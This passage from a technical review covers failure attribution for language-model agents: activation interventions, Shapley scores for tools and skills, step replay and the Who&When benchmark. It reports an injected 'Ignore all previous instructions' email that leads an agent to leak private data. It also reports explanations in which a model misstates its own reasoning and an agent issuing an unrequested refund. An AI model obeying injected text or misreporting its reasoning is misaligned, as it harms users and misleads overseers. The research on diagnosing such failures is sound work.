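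Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the line-break test on open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and found even less evidence of planning. In one setup, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not produce the corresponding rhyme. In a test that did not use features, Jacopin replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem. This produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin thinks these results limit where the Claude result applies but do not refute it.

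### Chosen concepts and unnatural activations

A probe can find only the concept it was trained to find. Learned features and direct inspection of the Sokoban channels reduce this problem because neither starts from a list of concepts. But people still have to label what they find, and 21 of the 96 channels have no label. Failing to find a plan is therefore weak evidence that none exists, since the network may represent one in a form nobody looked for.

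Changing activations raises the same problem as filling in missing features, because the result may be a state the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural activations that fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, r√2 from its centre. They found such shifts with three common methods, and note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features by up to 15.

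A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use and the behaviour happens to match the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how often this happens, and tests ways of detecting harmful shifts on cases where the answer is known. Disturbing the activations in random directions, as in the first Sokoban study, shows that large disturbances don't all have the same effect. Copying a complete set of activations from a real run, as Ma and Rui did, avoids extreme values, although the copied state may still not fit the rest of the text.

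The evidence is also narrow. The Sokoban network studied in 2024 has 1.29 million parameters, and its layout matches the board, which makes a plan unusually easy to find. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. In language models, most of the evidence concerns rhymes and articles, and Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen models use different mechanisms for the two. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) studies events in stories instead, and again tests separately whether a future event can be read from the model and whether steering changes what the model writes.

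## Language-model agents: which step caused the outcome

Probes and attribution graphs explain how a model arrives at one output. An agent built on a language model produces many outputs in a run, with tool results in between. Suppose a language model controls the parcel robot. It reads the request, decides to drive off without the key, finds the door locked and reports that it can't deliver the parcel. The log contains all these steps but doesn't show which one caused the failure.

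Attribution methods for agents differ in what they treat as a player. Removing a player often means running the agent again.

| Player | How the method removes it | What the scores divide |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Run the agent without it | Similarity to the original answer |
| Block of instructions | Delete it from the written procedure | Success rate |
| Component of the history | Score the final action before the model has seen it | Log-probability of the final action |
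| Step | Redraw the decision and rerun the rest | Probability of a bad outcome |

### Tools

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) computes Shapley values for an agent's tools. The characteristic function v(S) is the similarity between the agent's answer with only the tools in S and its answer with all of them, measured as the cosine similarity between the two answers' embeddings. The method leaves out each tool in turn, then samples other subsets. For eight tools, this takes about 130 runs instead of the 256 needed to cover every subset.

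Horovicz tested the method on GPT-4o-mini. When the agent had to calculate (5 + 6) × 3, the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98 in three repetitions. In another test, which added four irrelevant tools, the tool the question required averaged 0.53 and the irrelevant ones averaged 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts.

Removing the tool with the highest Shapley value lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the tool with the lowest. The Shapley values and these drops agree partly by construction, because the drop after removing one tool is one of the terms in that tool's Shapley value.

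A tool can also score highly without helping. If a database gives the robot the wrong location for the key and the robot repeats it, the database can get a high score because the answer would have been different without it. Horovicz adds that the scores don't measure what tools achieve together or how the order of the calls matters.

### Steps of a written procedure

Many agents follow a *skill*, a written procedure for a type of task. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into blocks of instructions and treats each block as a player. To evaluate a set S of blocks, it deletes the other blocks, keeps those in S in their original order, and takes the agent's success rate as v(S).

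They computed exact Shapley values for three skills with 9, 10 and 11 blocks, which have 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions. Each version ran on three test cases, so the largest skill alone took 6,144 runs. Success fell faster when they removed blocks in order of Shapley value than when they removed them by simpler scores or at random.

One of the most useful blocks, with a value of 0.1155, was an instruction on when a scheduling agent should consider moving a job to another machine. A sentence about why Word documents split up placeholder text scored −0.0194. With three test cases per version, a value that close to zero is weak evidence of harm, but it suggests that the agent could do without the sentence.

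For longer skills, Liu and colleagues choose to run versions that differ by one block from many versions already tested, because each such pair shows the effect of one block. In a pilot with ten blocks, 99 versions gave 206 of these pairs, while ordinary sampling of random orders gave 130, of which 115 were distinct.

Liu and colleagues warn that in a tightly linked procedure, a high value may only mean that the whole procedure fails without the block. If the robot followed a five-step procedure exactly and needed every step, each would get 1/5. But a language model can fill in a missing instruction. If it unlocks the door without being told to, "unlock the door" gets a score of zero, although the action is still necessary. The scores therefore measure how much the agent needs the text. They don't show whether the instructions are in the right order, which would require something like position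 scores.

### Components of the history

Both methods need new runs. Qian and colleagues instead score a recorded run, which doesn't have to be a failure. In one of their examples, a customer asks only about a late delivery, but a memory of good ratings after earlier refunds leads the customer-service agent to issue a refund.

Let C₁, …, Cᵢ be the first i components of the history and a the final action. The method reveals the history one component at a time and computes the gain

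gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the robot's model gives "pick up the key" a probability of 0.1 after reading the request and 0.8 after the door sensor reports "locked". The sensor reading has a gain of log(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.08. If a camera image then confirms that the door is locked and the probability stays at 0.8, the image has a gain of 0. If the image had come first, it would have received the credit instead. When two pieces of evidence are both needed, the later one gets most of the credit. An asymmetric Shapley value assigns credit the same way when only one order is allowed.

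Within a high-scoring component, the method then scores each sentence s by adding two numbers. One is how far log p(a) falls when s is removed, and the other is log p(a) with s alone minus log p(a) with the full context. The full-context term cancels, so the sum is

log p(a | only s) − log p(a | everything except s).

In one test, an agent read an email that contained the words "Ignore all previous instructions" and then sent private data to a stranger. The email scored highest among the components, and the injected instruction scored highest among the sentences.

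Qian and colleagues built eight such runs with Llama-3.1-70B and asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have influenced the final action. In 93.75% of cases, the top-ranked sentence was one that all five had marked, compared with 81.25% when sentences were scored only by the effect of leaving them out. These are 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference may come from two cases. The people marked sentences that looked influential to them, but nobody knows for certain which sentences influenced the action.

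### Labels for whole runs

Chaduvula and colleagues argue that attribution can't reliably diagnose an agent's failures and that labelled logs can. They had an agent attempt 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Another language model, GPT-5, read each log without seeing the outcome and marked which of six rules the agent had broken. One rule, state tracking, required the agent to keep a consistent record of the situation.

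| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a state-tracking violation | 52.6% | 19.4% |

| | With a violation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeeded | 37.5% | 73.5% |

These rates correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. But the paper lists 22 failures and 28 successes, so at least three runs seem to count as failures in one place and successes in another. The sample is also small, and although Fisher's exact test on the implied counts gives p ≈ 0.03, the result is not significant after correcting for the six rules tested.

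Even a solid association wouldn't show that losing track caused the failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that failing agents on the airline tasks also tend to work longer, which gives them more opportunities to lose track. The labels also depend on the judge. When Naagarajan and Streif used a smaller model, Mistral-24B, to judge whether τ-bench runs had succeeded, it labeled 99% of them failures. GPT-5 is stronger and had a different task, but its labels still need checking against human ones.

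The comparison with SHAP is even weaker. Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six labels and ran SHAP on it. They conclude that SHAP can summarise which rules matter overall but can't locate what went wrong in a run. But the regression's inputs didn't include steps, so SHAP couldn't have identified one. The experiment doesn't test attribution of the agent's own decisions, which Qian and colleagues attempt.

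The average scores also don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted chance of success. Incorrect tool calls had almost the same average SHAP size as state tracking (0.415 and 0.422), yet they were more common in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were minor errors the agent could recover from.

### Rerunning the agent from one step

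To find out whether a step caused the outcome, one can change it and see what happens. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, does this in five stages:

1. Record the run, including everything the model had read before each decision.
2. Choose a step and keep all earlier steps as they were.
3. Redraw the decision at that step from the same model with the same context.
4. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
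5. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the observed run, with a confidence interval for the difference.

Step 3 doesn't tell the model to do better. It measures how often the model would have chosen differently by chance.

Suppose the robot confirms the request, decides whether to fetch the key, and then drives to the door. It fetches the key 70% of the time, but in this run it didn't. Once it has driven off, it never goes back.

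| Redrawn step | Share of reruns that fail | Difference from the observed run |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the request | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Decide whether to fetch the key | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Drive to the door | 1 | 0 |

Confirming the request doesn't affect the key, but redrawing that step also redraws every later decision, including the one about the key. Shah therefore uses a *point-of-commitment* rule, which selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here that step is the decision about the key, after which the failure is certain.

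The rule selects the last good chance to avoid the failure, which may come after the problem began. If the robot sometimes went back for the key after finding the door locked, the rule could select the later decision to give up. The selected step can also change with the number of reruns, because more reruns make smaller effects detectable.

Redrawing also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the robot always drove off without the key, every rerun would fail and every step would have an effect of zero. For such cases, the program can instead force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model from that step on.

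### Failures that need two mistakes

Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. The robot might leave its key behind and fail to ask a colleague to open the door. The effect of one step therefore depends on what happens to the other. Let q be the probability that a redrawn step goes wrong, independently of the other step.

| | q close to 0 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each step, other mistake kept | 1 | 0.7 |
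| Sum of the two effects | 2 | 1.4 |
| Effect of each step, other step redrawn | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the two effects | 0 | 0.42 |
| Shapley value of each step | 1/2 | 0.455 |
| Sum of the Shapley values | 1 | 0.91 |

If the other mistake stays in place, correcting either step prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible. If the other step is redrawn and almost never goes wrong, neither seems to matter. Shah's Shapley version treats v(S) as the probability of failure when the steps in S keep their original actions and the program redraws the rest. With q = 0.3, v is 0.09 for no steps, 0.3 for one and 1 for both, so each step gets

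½(0.3 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.3) = 0.455.

Shah tested the program on a simulated case with a known total of 0.91, which corresponds to q = 0.3. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

As with the AND and OR rules, an equal split doesn't show that both mistakes were necessary. If either mistake alone would have caused the failure and the robot made both, each step again gets 1/2 when q is close to 0, but the engineer has to fix both steps instead of one. The engineer can tell the two cases apart by rerunning the task with only one step corrected.

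Keeping a later action while redrawing an earlier one can also create off-distribution runs. For example, the robot may try to turn a key in the lock even though it never picked up the key in that run.

### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems of several language-model agents. An algorithm generated most of the systems, and one was built by hand. The benchmark labels each failure with its *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. For the robot that sometimes goes back for its key, the decisive error would be driving off without the key, even if the point-of-commitment rule selected giving up at the door.

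Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels at first and settled these by discussion. They judged whether a correction would have helped but didn't rerun the agents to check.

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in successive halves. Reading one step at a time was best for finding the exact step responsible, with an average accuracy of 14.2%, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the responsible agent, with an accuracy of 53.5%.

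Accuracy has since risen a great deal. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report 52.7% accuracy in identifying the exact step with GLM-5.2. They also ran the 2025 methods with the same model on all 184 failures.

| Method, with GLM-5.2 | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| One step at a time | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Successive halves | 31.5% | 60.9% |
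| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% |

Part of the improvement seems to come from newer models, and much of the rest comes from the method. But the method is little better than giving the model the whole log if someone only wants to know roughly where to look.

DeFA first uses a language model to identify which steps drew on information from earlier ones. These links resemble a plan's causal links, except that the model infers them from text. DeFA then traces the links forwards and backwards from suspicious steps. In one failure, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the cause.

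In tests of *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), links showing where information came from gave mixed results on their own, but checking whether each agent had used its source correctly raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four data sets examined.

Another method may already have surpassed DeFA's 52.7%. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that their method beats the previous best methods by 3.45 percentage points on the hand-built system and 4.40 on the generated ones. It also searches for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Both it and DeFA use a language model to judge whether a correction would have helped, and neither reruns the agents to check.

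On 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA reaches 80.3% accuracy. Researchers made these runs fail by inserting errors, so the location of each error is known. DeFA's accuracy may not carry over to mistakes that agents make on their own.

### When no step is decisive

High accuracy can also come from how the failures were labeled. Naagarajan and Streif found that on several sets of τ-bench failures, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had stopped before finishing, and the convention was to label the point where they stopped. The same method does much worse on Who&When. It is right 12% of the time for the hand-built system, though that still beats Zhang and colleagues' three basic methods with GPT-4o, the best of which reached 8.8%.

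Naagarajan and Streif then looked for steps that had made success impossible. They replayed each τ-bench run on a fresh copy of the database and checked after every change whether the correct actions could still produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) contained a step that made that result unreachable. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. It was 87.4% for telecom tasks in a later version of the benchmark, with a different agent.

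Most of these agents are in the same position as the robot that gives up at the locked door. The robot could still go back for the key, so no single action has made the delivery impossible. It fails because it doesn't go back, and which step gets labeled decisive is partly the labeler's choice.

### The agent's own reasons

An agent often writes down its reasons before it acts. The robot might write, "The door is locked, so I'll get the key first," which gives both the order of its actions and their purpose. But Chaduvula and colleagues caution that such reasons are self-reported and can differ from what drove the behaviour.

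Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also found two cases in which the same model's explanation didn't match how it had reached its answer. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one. Its attribution graph instead showed one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. In the other case, a user suggested an answer to a calculation that the model couldn't do. The model wrote out steps that seemed to confirm the answer, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. These cases show that a convincing explanation can be wrong, although two examples from a small 2024 model don't show how often this happens with agents.

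A written reason can get a high attribution score without being the real reason for the action. In the refund example, the memory of good ratings could lead the agent both to write "a refund will resolve this" and to issue the refund. The sentence would then predict the action well, even though the agent acted because of the remembered ratings.

A better test is to change the fact that the reason mentions. We can replace the sensor reading "locked" with "unlocked" and rerun the robot many times from that point. If it fetches the key just as often, the locked door did not cause it to do so. If it now drives straight to the door, the reading mattered, although other things may have too. To test whether the agent relies on its written reason, we can edit the reason and leave the sensor reading unchanged.

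### Replay costs and real side effects

Reruns soon require a lot of computation. For a run of 50 steps, redrawing each step 20 times takes 1,000 partial runs. A Shapley estimate with 10 random orders and 20 reruns for each set of steps takes about 10,000. Shah's program doesn't reuse results between orders, because that would make the confidence intervals misleadingly narrow. AgentSHAP's default of sampling half the subsets is practical for eight tools, but for twenty it would need more than 500,000 runs. Qian and colleagues' component scores need only one probability per component and no new tool calls, but they require access to the model's probabilities.

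An exact replay isn't always possible, because hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah therefore reports how often a replayed model chooses the same action as before. In Shah's tests, a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replayed exactly.

Rerunning an agent is harder when its actions have real effects. Rerunning one that issues refunds could pay the customer 20 times, and an email can't be unsent. Shah's demonstrations use only simulated tools and leave real side effects out of scope. Replaying recorded tool results is safe, but it works only until the agent makes a call that wasn't in the original run. If the robot asks for the first time whether a colleague can open the door, the log contains no reply to replay. τ-bench avoids this because its environment is a database that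 researchers can reset. For an agent that works with real customers or real doors, someone would first have to build a simulator, and the reruns would then show what caused the failure in the simulator, which might differ from the real cause.
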